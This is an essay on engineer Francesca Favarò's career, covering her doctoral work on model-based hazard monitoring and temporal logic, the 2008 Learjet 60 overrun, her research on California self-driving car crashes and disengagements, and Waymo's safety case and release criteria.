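# Francesca Favarò: From Aerospace Risk Research to Waymo Safety

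## Aerospace training and doctoral research on preventing accidents

Francesca M. Favarò is an aerospace engineer who works on system safety, which aims to prevent accidents in complicated machines and the organisations that run them. She earned two degrees at the Politecnico di Milano, in 2008 and 2011, then another master's in 2014 and a doctorate in 2016 at the Georgia Institute of Technology. From 2016 she taught aviation at San José State University and ran a laboratory on the risks of autonomous vehicles. In 2020 she joined Waymo, a self-driving car company that began as a Google project. She has led its safety best practices team and managed the development of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

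In this field, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a worn tyre on an aircraft or a blind spot in a car's sensors. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so the same worn tyre carries more risk on a jet at takeoff speed than on a baggage cart. Residual risk is the risk left after safety measures are in place. If mechanics check tyre pressures before every flight, fewer tyres will burst, but some still will, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

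Favarò earned a degree in aerospace engineering and then one in space engineering in Milan. Her master's thesis dealt with hybrid rocket engines, and she did the research for it during a year at the University of California, Irvine, according to San José State University. Her adviser at Georgia Tech was Joseph Saleh, who studies how accidents happen in industries as different as mining and oil refining. The Zonta International foundation awarded her an Amelia Earhart Fellowship for 2015–16, and she defended her dissertation on 4 March 2016, according to San José State University's *Latest News*.

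### The trouble with analysing risk once

In that dissertation, *Safety Supervisory Control, Model-Based Hazard Monitoring, and Temporal Logic* (2016), Favarò starts from the shortcomings of probabilistic risk assessment. The method took hold after a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors and later spread to the chemical and aerospace industries. Analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They draw trees of events leading from an initial fault to an accident, put a probability on each branch from past data or expert opinion, and rank the scenarios by expected frequency. They usually do this before the system goes into service.

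The result is often an upper limit on the probability of failure. Favarò gives the example of requiring that the probability of an engine-control computer failing during takeoff or landing be below 3.5 in a billion. A regulator can use a figure like that to certify an aircraft, but it is no use to a pilot dealing with a burst tyre.

She also criticizes traditional trees for ignoring the order and timing of failures, which can determine the outcome, and for covering only the scenarios the analyst thought of. Other researchers had already built dynamic versions that simulate a system over time. Favarò credits these with finding accident paths that the older method misses, but they need a great deal of data and computing power and still rely on expert judgement.

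Software fits the traditional method badly because code does not age, whereas engineers can measure how fast a valve wears out. A program can also help cause a crash while running exactly as written, so Foreman, Favarò and Saleh prefer "software contribution" to "software failure" in *Analysis of Software Contributions to Military Aviation and Drone Mishaps* (2014). They found that these contributions arise in operational situations that developers and testers had generally not considered. A longer study, *Software in Military Aviation and Drone Mishaps* (Foreman, Favarò and colleagues, 2015), drew on reports from the US Air Force's accident investigation board. Foreman and colleagues want software experts to take part in investigations and every accident report to include a section on software. Because they selected mishaps in which software had played a part, their work describes how code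 contributes to accidents but cannot show how often it does.

### Estimating how close an accident is

Favarò's alternative borrows from control theory, the mathematics of controlling machines. An engineer first describes the system with state variables, the smallest set of quantities that, together with the inputs, determines what the system does next. A simple oil tank needs only one, the height of the oil, h. The model then gives the rate at which h changes as oil flows in and out.

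Next the engineer chooses an accident to guard against and defines a "hazard level", H, from the state variables. Despite the name, H is not a probability. It measures how near the system is to that accident, on a scale where 1 means that the accident has begun. For an overflowing tank:

H(t) = h(t) / h_max

A tank that is 70 per cent full has a hazard level of 0.7, however it filled. Measuring hazard this way saves work compared with event trees, because analysts don't have to list every way the tank could overflow and assign each a probability.

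The model also yields an estimate of the time left if nobody intervenes:

ΔT = (1 − H) / (rate of change of H)

Favarò proposes a live map that plots every monitored hazard by its level and its time to accident, so that operators can rank hazards by urgency without using probabilities. In a hypothetical example, a tank that is 70% full and filling by 1% of its capacity a minute will overflow in 30 minutes. A tank that is 40% full and filling by 10% a minute will overflow in six minutes, so it needs attention first even though it is emptier.

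The other half of the method is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Computer scientists use it to specify how programs should behave and to check that they do. Favarò and Saleh (2016), in *Temporal Logic for System Safety Properties and Hazard Monitoring*, begin with the simplest safety property there is:

□¬A

The square means "always" and the hooked sign means "not", so the formula means that accident A never occurs. A computer can check this only after someone defines A in measurable terms. The hazard level provides that definition, so the property becomes □(H < 1), which means that the hazard level always stays below the value at which the accident begins.

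Other useful properties follow the same pattern. Favarò's version of the fail-safe principle requires that, if a component fails, H stays below a critical threshold and does not rise afterwards. These formulas are not specific to one machine, so an engineer can keep them in a library and supply a new H for each system.

A program continuously compares the properties with the model and issues a warning when the system violates one. A supervisor then intervenes, which can be an automatic controller but in the dissertation is usually a person. An operator closes a valve or shuts down the process, or, if the violation appears in a design-stage simulation, an engineer changes the design. Favarò and Saleh later published the combined framework as a journal article, *Application of temporal logic for safety supervisory control and model-based hazard monitoring* (2018).

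### A rejected takeoff

The dissertation's main test case is the crash of a Learjet 60 business jet that overran the runway at Columbia Metropolitan Airport in South Carolina on 19 September 2008, killing both pilots and two of the four passengers. About 30 seconds into the takeoff, its under-inflated main tyres disintegrated. The aircraft had just reached V1, the decision speed beyond which pilots should normally continue the takeoff. The crew chose to stop and called for reverse thrust.

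The exploding tyres had damaged the squat switches, sensors that detect the weight of the aircraft on its landing gear. The engine-control computer allowed the reversers to deploy only when those switches indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, to prevent deployment in flight. Without that signal, the software classed the aircraft as airborne. It overrode the pilots' request for reverse thrust and switched to forward thrust in proportion to the amount they had requested, so the aircraft sped up.

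Favarò rebuilt the 51 seconds up to the first collision in Simulink, a simulation program, and compared the model's distance, speed and acceleration with the values in the accident report. She then asked whether a check could have prevented the computer's error. Her answer is a formula that describes the contradiction:

●(s ≠ 0) ∧ (s = 0) ∧ ■(v < V_r)

Here s is the signal from the squat switches, v is the aircraft's speed and V_r is the rotation speed, at which the pilot lifts the nose. The black circle means "at the previous instant", the black square means "at every instant so far" and ∧ means "and". The condition is true when the switches indicated the ground a moment ago, they now indicate the air, and the aircraft has never been fast enough to take off. In the simulation, it became true when the tyres burst. Favarò recommends that the computer check this condition before it overrides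 a pilot's request for reverse thrust.

The check is sensible but narrow. In Favarò's plot, the hazard level falls back to zero after about five seconds because the aircraft has passed rotation speed, even though it is still on the runway. If the tyres had burst a little later, the formula would not have detected the hazard.

Favarò then asks whether the crew should have tried to stop at all. V1 is an imperfect guide. She cites Airbus figures in which about 26 per cent of runway excursions followed takeoffs that pilots had rejected below that speed. She defines a different hazard level as the distance the aircraft needs to stop divided by the distance available, including the safety area beyond the end of the runway. With badly degraded brakes, the crew could have stopped safely only in about the first 25 seconds of the takeoff, and the tyres burst some five seconds after that. She argues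 that a display of this hazard level would have shown the pilots that they should take off and deal with the problem in the air.

That conclusion is less certain than the calculation behind it, because the index measures the danger of stopping but not the danger of flying with burst tyres and damaged landing gear. Another of her simulations shows that if the computer had carried out the pilots' commands, the aircraft would have stopped beyond the runway but short of the concrete post it struck. Favarò explains that the 25-second figure differs because it assumes worse brakes than the crew had, and that she meant it to be conservative.

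In the same simulation, Favarò ran the model twice, once with the pilots' commands and once with the computer's output, and the two simulated flights diverged at about 33 seconds. An additional warning triggered by that discrepancy would have given the crew roughly 18 seconds before the first collision. Experiments would be needed to determine whether pilots could have used it in that time, and she left the design and testing of displays to future work.

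### Barriers that conceal hazards

The idea of comparing what operators think is happening with what is happening came from earlier work on nuclear power. In *Observability-in-Depth*, Favarò and Saleh (2014) looked for the weak point in defence-in-depth, the industry's basic safety strategy. Designers use several barriers of different kinds, some to prevent faults, others to stop them from escalating, and the last ones to limit the damage. Barriers can be physical, like a containment building, or procedural and organisational. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes the aim as ensuring that no single human error or equipment failure at one level can spread to the next or harm the public.

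The strategy depends on working barriers, but it can make their condition hard to check. If two of a plant's four barriers fail unnoticed, the plant may run as smoothly as before while its operators count on protection they no longer have.

Favarò and Saleh describe two ways this happens. First, a physical barrier can block the view. When a coal company seals off a worked-out section of a mine, methane can build up behind the seal to an explosive concentration, between 5 and 15 per cent of the air, without the miners knowing. Favarò and Saleh attribute the 2006 disaster at the Sago mine in West Virginia, which killed 12 miners, to such a build-up. Second, good barriers absorb the effects of small faults, which removes the symptoms that would have alerted an operator to them.

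Their remedy, observability-in-depth, requires designers and operators to monitor emerging hazards and the state of every barrier, and to work out what accident could follow from what they find. This goes further than observability in control theory, where engineers infer a system's internal state from its inputs and outputs. A dormant fault leaves no trace in the normal output, so people have to look for it directly. Favarò's dissertation mentions the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people, as a clear case of neglect. Operators had overfilled a 170-foot tower whose level sensors covered only five feet.

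In December 2013, Favarò and Saleh searched the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's event reports for evidence from nuclear plants. The keyword search returned 89 reports for unmonitored release paths and 1,477 for loss of containment. They examined several of these cases, along with the Three Mile Island reactor accident, and concluded that poor observability had played a part and that the industry should treat their principle as an essential complement to defence-in-depth. Their argument depends on the case studies, because the keyword counts don't show how many of the events better monitoring would have prevented. Plants already used "risk monitors", software that recalculates risk as equipment goes in and out of service. Favarò and Saleh acknowledge these tools and classify them under the new principle.

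### Limits of the method

A monitor of this kind depends on an accurate model and a complete list of hazards. If analysts don't think of a type of accident, they won't define a hazard level for it, and it won't appear on the map. Favarò claims that her approach can do away with expert guesses about probabilities, but she acknowledges that it shifts the burden to the analysts who build the model and choose what to measure. They need detailed knowledge of the system and, in her word, "ingenuity". Her method also leaves out organisational causes, such as poor management, which her own review of the literature treats as a major source of accidents.

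Favarò advises analysts to start from regulations, past accidents in similar systems and the hazard-identification exercises that conventional risk analysts already carry out. They should build a small model first and add detail only where the results show it is needed. They should also give uncertainty ranges with their estimates of the time to an accident. She presents the method as a complement to probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers still need for certification.

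Another weakness of the Learjet study is that she chose the checks already knowing how the flight had ended. The study covers one scenario, with inputs taken from the accident record. For future work she proposes model checking, a computer science technique in which a program searches the states a model can reach and returns a counterexample if any of them violates a given property. This would uncover sequences of events that no analyst had thought to simulate, but the number of states grows so quickly with the size of the system that large models become hard to search. The search also covers only what the model includes, so it could have exposed the Learjet's flaw in advance only if an engineer had included a squat switch that can fail on the ground.

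## San José State University and research on self-driving car disengagements

In autumn 2016 Favarò joined San José State University's Department of Aviation and Technology as an assistant professor. Her doctoral work had dealt with warning operators that an accident is near. In California, where companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads, she took up the related problem of what happens when a car's software stops driving and a person has to take over.

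In her first semester she founded the RiSA2S laboratory (Risk and Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems), and in 2017 she became a research associate at the university's Mineta Transportation Institute. The institute managed her larger grants. The university lists $74,000 in federal money to study drivers' reactions to disengagements, $73,000 for work on smartphones and driving, and $61,000 from the state for a project on drones in cities. It promoted her to associate professor with tenure in 2020, the year she took leave to join Waymo. She no longer teaches there, but her university profile page still lists her as an assistant professor.

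### California's crash reports

Engineers grade vehicle automation from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Favarò calls levels 1 to 3 "semi-autonomous" because a person remains the backup. When she began this research, California required a trained driver behind the wheel of every test car, whatever its level.

A disengagement occurs when a car in testing leaves automated mode and the driver takes control. California's definition, which Zhang (2021) quotes, covers both failures that the technology detects and situations in which the driver must take over for safety. From 2014, companies had to send the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly list of disengagements and the miles they had driven. They also had 10 business days to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death.

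Favarò began with collisions. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers all 26 reports filed between September 2014 and March 2017. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, filed 84 per cent of them because it drove far more than anyone else. The researchers tabulated each crash, looked up the intersection and sketched the vehicles' positions.

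Most of the crashes were minor. In 60 per cent of them the vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 mph, and only two caused injuries. The researchers judged the self-driving car to be at fault in four cases, and in two of those a person was driving it. However, the descriptions of who did what come from reports the companies wrote.

Rear-end collisions made up 62 per cent of the test cars' crashes, compared with about 30 per cent in ordinary traffic, and the test car was nearly always the one hit from behind. Favarò and colleagues take this to mean that the technology was effectively preventing other kinds of crash, but their own rates don't support that reading. They calculate one crash per 42,000 miles for the test cars and one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. Excluding rear-end collisions from both groups, the test cars still crashed about six times as often per mile.

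Those rates aren't a fair comparison either. The national total covers crashes that police recorded, while the 26 California reports include two in which neither vehicle was damaged. In four others, the test driver was driving in conventional mode. Favarò and colleagues call their frequencies preliminary and cite Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's estimate that a reliable figure for acceptable fatality rates would require 100 cars to drive around the clock for 12.5 years without an accident.

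They also plotted cumulative crashes against cumulative miles, hoping to see the curve flatten as the software improved, but it did not. The two totals had a correlation of 0.986. Totals that can only rise will nearly always correlate closely, so the lack of flattening is the more useful result.

Favarò turned to disengagements because of how drivers and software behaved just before impact. The software did not hand back control by itself in any of the 26 crashes. It reacted to the coming collision in only three, by braking, and each time the driver took over and tried something else. In 62 per cent of the rear-end collisions neither the driver nor the software detected the danger in time.

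### Why disengagement counts mislead

By January 2017, eleven companies had reported 5,326 disengagements to the DMV. In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) combined the fragmented data for 2014 to 2017. They examined trends, triggers and the average distance driven before a failure, and identified several shortcomings in the regulations. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), they also found that disengagements accumulated with test mileage. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) separately analysed almost the same number of disengagements in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*. They put the distance driven at 1,116,605 miles, which works out at one disengagement every 210 miles.

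Companies are hard to rank by disengagement figures because a low count can come from good software, quiet roads, or a test driver who is slow to intervene. A cautious driver who takes over early makes a crash less likely but adds a disengagement to the company's record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that the rate can also fall without any change to the software, because drivers come to trust the car.

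Disengagements depend partly on the driver. People initiated about half of them in a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016 and a quarter in a later study of California data by Boggs and colleagues. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* cites both sources. Some drivers take over only as a precaution, but the DMV set no standard categories for causes, which made it harder for researchers to distinguish precautionary takeovers from malfunctions.

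The reports also omit testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as driving under the permits required for commercial service. The DMV has cautioned against using the reports to compare companies, and did so again in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), its February announcement of that year's disengagement reports.

California has since dropped disengagement reporting. On 28 April 2026 the state adopted new rules, some of which take effect in stages, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that it removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies no longer have to report precautionary takeovers, but they must report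 when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated driving system (the hardware and software that do the driving) from working reliably.

Someone still has to decide which takeovers were precautionary, so some of the old ambiguity remains. Another new measure, hard braking, depends less on judgement. In the version the California DMV described in February, braking counted if it slowed the car by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or higher. Under the new rules, companies must also provide data on miles driven and immobilised vehicles, and prepare a safety case.

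### Taking back control

A count of disengagements doesn't measure how well people handle them. In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Dixit, Chand and Nair found that test drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz took an average of 0.83 seconds to react. The researchers also found that reaction times increased with miles driven, which they interpreted as growing trust in the car. In *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi returned to the road-test data, with reports up to 2017, to estimate expected response times and examine the effects of trust and experience.

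The road data came from cars with trained test drivers, and the DMV had asked for the time until the driver "assumed manual control" without specifying whether that meant steering, braking or accelerating. Favarò's group therefore put ordinary drivers in a simulator and timed all three. The experiment produced a report for the Mineta institute, *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and colleagues, 2019), and a journal article, *Quality of control takeover following disengagements in semi-automated vehicles* (Favarò, Seewald and colleagues, 2019). Philipp Seewald worked for fka, the German company whose subsidiary owned the simulator.

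The simulator was a stationary BMW facing a 220-degree screen. The researchers recruited 40 people, of whom four dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 18 men and 18 women. They divided the participants into three age groups (18–35, 35–55 and over 55) and varied both the car's speed when the automation stopped (55 or 65 mph) and the time before it stopped (up to 10 minutes, 10 to 20 minutes or 20 to 30 minutes).

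Each participant first drove manually on a route that included an S-shaped bend, which served as a baseline. The car then drove itself around a simulated highway while the participant watched the road. Just before an identical bend, the automation shut off, a voice repeated "Danger! Take back control" and an icon appeared on the central console. Unless the participant steered, the car would go straight. Many earlier experiments had given drivers advance notice or a visible reason to be alert, such as roadworks. In this one, participants knew only that a disengagement might happen, and had been told to stay in their lane.

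Every driver responded first by steering, most often after about 1.3 seconds, but they controlled the car poorly. The lane was 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, so the car crossed a marking if its centre drifted more than 0.85 metres from the middle of the lane. The median driver's largest drift was 0.54 metres in the manual drive and 1.17 metres after the disengagement. Twenty-five of the 36 drivers left their lane, and 24 of those 25 believed they had stayed in it.

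Participants' memories of using the pedals were also unreliable. About 78 per cent accelerated before braking, although they were entering a bend, and roughly a third of that group later recalled having braked. Half of all participants never saw the warning icon, which is a good argument for putting warnings on the windscreen instead of the console.

Speed had the clearest effect. The average maximum drift was 0.92 metres at 55 mph and 1.99 metres at 65, an increase of 116 per cent. To allow for people who drive badly in any simulator, the researchers also compared each driver with his or her own baseline:

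R = A_takeover / A_manual

Here A is the area between the car's path and the centre of the lane over the first 150 metres of the bend. A ratio above 1 means the driver did worse after the disengagement than in manual driving. The most common value was about 1.3.

Speed and nausea both complicate the ratio. Participants practised at around 60 mph, so those who took over at 55 probably had an easier bend than in their baseline drive. All eight people who improved on their baselines were in the 55 mph group. A baseline recorded after a few minutes also can't account for nausea that built up later. About 94 per cent of participants reported at least mild nausea, and 31 per cent thought it had affected their driving.

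Contrary to the researchers' expectations, drivers over 55 did at least as well as younger ones, though the oldest was only 65 and all were medically fit. In their statistical analysis, Favarò and colleagues report a significant effect of age on steering response time, with older drivers quicker at 55 mph, but they contradict this in their conclusions by saying there was no such effect. In both publications, they find no grounds in the drift results for an upper age limit. The effect of time spent in automated mode was unclear, and the researchers called for more tests.

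There were only two people for each combination of age, speed and duration, so the finer comparisons are unreliable. The simulator did not reproduce the physical forces of a real bend or pose any risk of injury, and participants knew that the session would last half an hour at most. A commuter who has used the same system for months without trouble may be much less alert. Favarò's literature survey includes an experiment by Eriksson and colleagues (2017) in which drivers took 4.56 seconds to complete a takeover in a simulator but 3.08 seconds in a Tesla on a closed track. The two settings differed in other ways besides realism, but the gap is a reason not to assume that simulator times match road times.

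Favarò and colleagues suggest a lower speed limit for automated driving when a person is the back-up, and propose discussing wider or dedicated lanes. The lower limit has reasonable support, since drift roughly doubled when speed rose by 10 mph, but two speeds are too few to show where the limit should be. The case for wider or dedicated lanes is weaker because the experiment didn't test them.

### Starting from zero

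Favarò wanted this research to influence regulation while officials were still writing it. In San José State University's *From Zero to Safety*, a profile of her laboratory, she describes the main difficulty of assessing a new technology as "starting from zero", with no rules or certification in place. She recommended that road regulators borrow from aviation's accident reporting, and pointed out that air traffic controllers had years of experience with the logistics of shared space. She wondered whether self-driving cars might need their own ground control centre.

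San José State University lists interviews she gave on similar subjects, to *The Verge* in 2016 about the crash of Facebook's Aquila drone, to *Wired* in 2018 about the ethics of testing self-driving cars in public, and to *TU-Automotive* the same year about what driverless technology could learn from aviation. Accident reporting was a sensible place to start because the car companies in her crash study described their own collisions, whereas independent investigators had reported on the Learjet accident in her dissertation.

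In the university profile she also attributes 94 per cent of car accidents to "human distraction and human error", and says she wants to find out whether self-driving vehicles are a better option. Favarò and colleagues had taken the figure from a 2015 report by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. That report concerns the "critical reason" for each crash, which is often the last failure in a chain of events and is not the same as the cause. For example, late braking can be the critical reason for a crash even if a worn tyre and a badly designed junction also contributed.

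The statistic therefore can't show that human error alone causes 94 per cent of accidents, or that automation would prevent that many, since software also makes mistakes. For example, someone classifying the Learjet crash in Favarò's dissertation by its critical reason might choose the pilots' decision to stop, which would leave out the under-inflated tyres and the engine software that sped the aircraft up.

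## Building the safety case at Waymo

By 2023, three years after joining Waymo, Favarò was its Safety Best Practices Lead and coordinated its work with standards organisations, according to her biography for *Safety for Automated Driving Systems & Waymo's Approach to Safety*, an episode of the podcast Building Better with Brandon Bartneck. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), a summary published that June for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also described her as managing the development of Waymo's safety case. In a December announcement, Waymo (2024) gave her title as Head of Safety Best Practices.

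In October 2020 Waymo published *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, a long account of how it decides that a car may drive with nobody at the wheel. Nick Webb and Daniel Smith were its primary authors, and Favarò was one of six other named contributors. They accept that software doesn't drink or get distracted, but they don't think this shows that a car is safe, because it compares the car only with people at their worst. They also consider an ordinary driving test too low a standard, since it doesn't cover emergencies.

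Waymo compares its cars with a competent, safe driver and adjusts the comparison to the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. Approval for residential streets with a 25 mph limit doesn't carry over to busier roads with a mix of limits. Major hardware changes and new software versions also need a new approval decision.

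### Defining "safe enough"

Car industry standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This definition allows some risk, because no activity is free of it. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for car electronics, a risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". American law uses a similar test to define motor vehicle safety.

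An engineer can't test a car against societal moral concepts, so the standards add two more terms. An acceptance criterion is a stated test of whether the level of risk is reasonable. A validation target is the value a company must meet to argue that it has satisfied the criterion. For example, a company could adopt the criterion that its cars injure cyclists no more often than careful human drivers do, and its target would then be a maximum number of such injuries per million miles.

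*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), the full paper behind Favarò's summary, explains how Waymo selects its criteria and how it argues that together they are sufficient. Favarò, Laura Fraade-Blanar and Scott Schnelle were the primary authors, and six colleagues are also credited. The paper uses the definition of a safety case in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. That definition requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Waymo's case covers the whole driverless taxi service, including dispatching and roadside assistance.

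Favarò and her co-authors divide hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its equipment, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a pedestrian. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet, such as an intruder getting into a car.

The categories overlap, and a hazard in one category may need a remedy from another. For example, a blind spot is an architectural hazard, but the software can reduce the danger by slowing the car where the sensors' view is blocked. The paper connects this mixing of remedies to defence-in-depth, which Favarò had studied with Saleh.

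### Judging how a car drives

The 2023 paper gives the most attention to behavioural hazards because engineers have less established guidance for them. It sorts acceptance criteria along five dimensions. The first is severity, or how badly someone could be hurt. The second is the car's role. A Waymo car is the responder if a cyclist unexpectedly swerves in front of it, and the initiator if it cuts across the cyclist's path.

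The third dimension is the capability under test: obeying traffic law, staying out of conflicts, or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun. The fourth is whether the system is working normally or with a fault, such as a failed sensor. The last is the level of aggregation, meaning whether reviewers judge a single encounter or a rate calculated from many.

Mapping a test onto these dimensions shows what it leaves out. In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its software with a computer model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, in conflicts that someone else starts. The tests therefore provide no evidence about conflicts the car starts itself or about driving with a fault, and only weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Other methods have to cover those areas. Even with the mapping, deciding how much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement.

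Favarò had objected in her dissertation to analysing risk once, before a system goes into service. Waymo repeats the analysis in a "safety determination lifecycle" with three stages:

1. Safety as an emergent development property: engineers build safety in while they design and test the system.
2. Safety as an acceptable prediction or observation: the company decides whether a particular version is ready for a particular deployment.
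3. Safety as continuous confidence growth: staff compare the predictions with what happens on the road.

Serious crashes are rare, so in 2023 the authors expected to need years of driving before collision statistics alone could give them high confidence.

Favarò and her coauthors also propose a check on the safety case itself, called the Case Credibility Assessment. To make the argument credible, the case's writers must justify each criterion and show that the criteria together support the conclusion. To make the evidence credible, they must show that each method is rigorous and covers enough situations. For example, a precise simulator with no night driving would fail on coverage. The check on implementation uses internal audits and lessons from running the fleet to determine whether people follow the processes the case describes.

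### Twelve criteria for a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, which Waymo published in 2025, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues list the twelve criteria the company uses at the second stage and state that no single one is sufficient. Some concern how well the car drives, while others concern whether people at the company have finished their safety work. Ten are summarised below.

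| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards and reduced those above a set level of risk |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable check for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car compares with a reference driver when others create a conflict |
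| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | How the car handles situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with known bugs, judged by the worst harm each could plausibly cause |
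| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed the remaining risks above "very low" and resolved them on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor cars in service and can suspend operations |

The other two are predicted collision risk and impeded progress. Predicted collision risk deals with the precautionary takeovers that made California's disengagement counts hard to interpret. Suppose a test driver takes over because a van is edging out of a side street. Waymo's engineers can use the recorded drive to simulate what would have happened without the takeover, including how the van's driver would have reacted. If the simulation ends in a collision, they estimate its severity.

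Waymo combines simulated collisions with real collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service to predict the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity. It compares this prediction with a benchmark for human drivers, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Reviewers then consider how confident they are in the difference. They also check whether the new release does better than earlier ones, whether known engineering changes explain the improvement, and how the car handles particular kinds of encounter.

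The prediction depends heavily on how the simulation models other people. If the simulated van driver brakes more readily than a real one would, the predicted collision rate will be too low. Webb and colleagues acknowledge "a fair degree of uncertainty" about both human reactions and the human benchmark. Waymo uses closed-course tests to check that its simulated car brakes like the real one, but those tests can't show how other people will react in traffic.

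A car could keep its own collision rate low by stopping whenever its software was unsure. The impeded progress criterion guards against this by setting target rates for improper stops, slowing and strandings. Unlike a temporary stop, a stranding requires someone to retrieve the car. Waymo can measure how long these events last relative to how much the fleet drives, so a large fleet doesn't look worse because it covers more miles.

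Reviewers examine events near high-speed roads, delays to other vehicles, and trips that end with staff recovering the car from somewhere other than a depot. They also estimate how much the stopping and slowing adds to the predicted collision rate, because a driver behind may hit a car that stops without good reason. A stranded car can also do harm without a collision by blocking a fire engine.

### Averages and single events

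Some of Waymo's criteria use rates for the whole fleet, and others depend on what the car did in one situation. Favarò and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that choosing between them is a "false choice". A fleet could have fewer injury crashes than human drivers but regularly drive past school buses while children are getting off, which most people would find unacceptable. Another fleet could pass every scenario its engineers thought to test and still crash too often in situations they had missed.

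The paper relates the dispute to two schools of ethics. Utilitarians judge actions by their total consequences, which favours fleet-wide statistics, while deontologists judge whether an action follows the right principles. According to the paper, a company can use both kinds of measure without settling that debate. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favarò, Victor and colleagues, 2023) had similarly argued that Waymo's crash record needs other kinds of analysis alongside it.

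This is a good reason to collect both kinds of evidence, but somebody still has to decide what to do when they conflict, such as whether to approve a release that would prevent many ordinary crashes but introduce a rare, alarming one.

### Who approves a release

Waymo gives that decision to three tiers of people. Each method has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets and writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, a group of executives, approves the targets in advance and later approves or rejects the release.

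The board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, or allow more driving in one city than another because the weather there is easier to predict. It can also cap the fleet's total mileage, which reduces the expected harm because:

expected collisions = collisions per million miles × millions of miles driven

Suppose a company predicts that a release will be involved in 0.2 injury collisions per million miles (these figures are invented). It should expect two injury collisions if the fleet drives 10 million miles without a cap, and 0.2 if it caps the fleet at 1 million miles. If the true rate is instead 1 per million miles, the uncapped fleet would have about ten injury collisions and the capped fleet about one.

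The cap limits the damage from a bad prediction while staff look for signs of one, but it doesn't make any individual trip safer, and it gives staff less evidence. If collisions occur independently at the higher rate, the capped fleet still has a 37 per cent chance of having no injury collisions. A clean record over that distance would be weak evidence that the prediction was right, so the company also needs to study near misses and other early warnings.

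### What outsiders cannot check

The 2025 paper includes no numerical targets. Its criterion for high-severity situations gives even the frequency at which engineers should prioritise a group of scenarios as "X%". Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, but the paper doesn't specify how much better the cars must be.

Favarò and colleagues reply that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but first need to agree on what to measure. They present the criteria as a first step and refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets. Their point about common standards is reasonable, but Waymo already needs its own targets to approve a release and could publish them without waiting for the rest of the industry to adopt them.

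Waymo also published its method for building a safety case without publishing the case itself. Favarò and her colleagues call the 2023 paper "a methods paper, not a results paper" and argue that people need to understand the approach before they can assess the arguments. Other engineers can criticise the published framework, but they can't use it to check whether Waymo's evidence supports a particular claim.

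The overall decision is also qualitative. Waymo has no formula for weighing a good collision forecast against a weak cybersecurity result, and none of the criteria formally takes priority, though a single event can block a release and has done so. Waymo argues that nobody can yet reliably combine such different risks into one number. That is a fair objection to a single score, which could give false precision, but without one, two competent boards could disagree about the same reports.

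Setting targets before the review makes it harder for managers to lower the bar after seeing the results. But the same board approves both the targets and the release, so the protection is weaker than it would be with an outside body involved. The process also relies on the expert judgement that Favarò had hoped to reduce in her doctoral work, since Waymo's specialists use their expertise to set the targets, as the 2025 paper openly states.

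### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, has a more basic objection to safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Waymo's definition matches hers, so her criticism applies to it directly.

In testimony on offshore drilling, published as MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she warns of confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore contrary evidence. They may also spend their time on paperwork instead of improving the design. Her main example is a British Nimrod military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes the official review, which found that the Nimrod's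 safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

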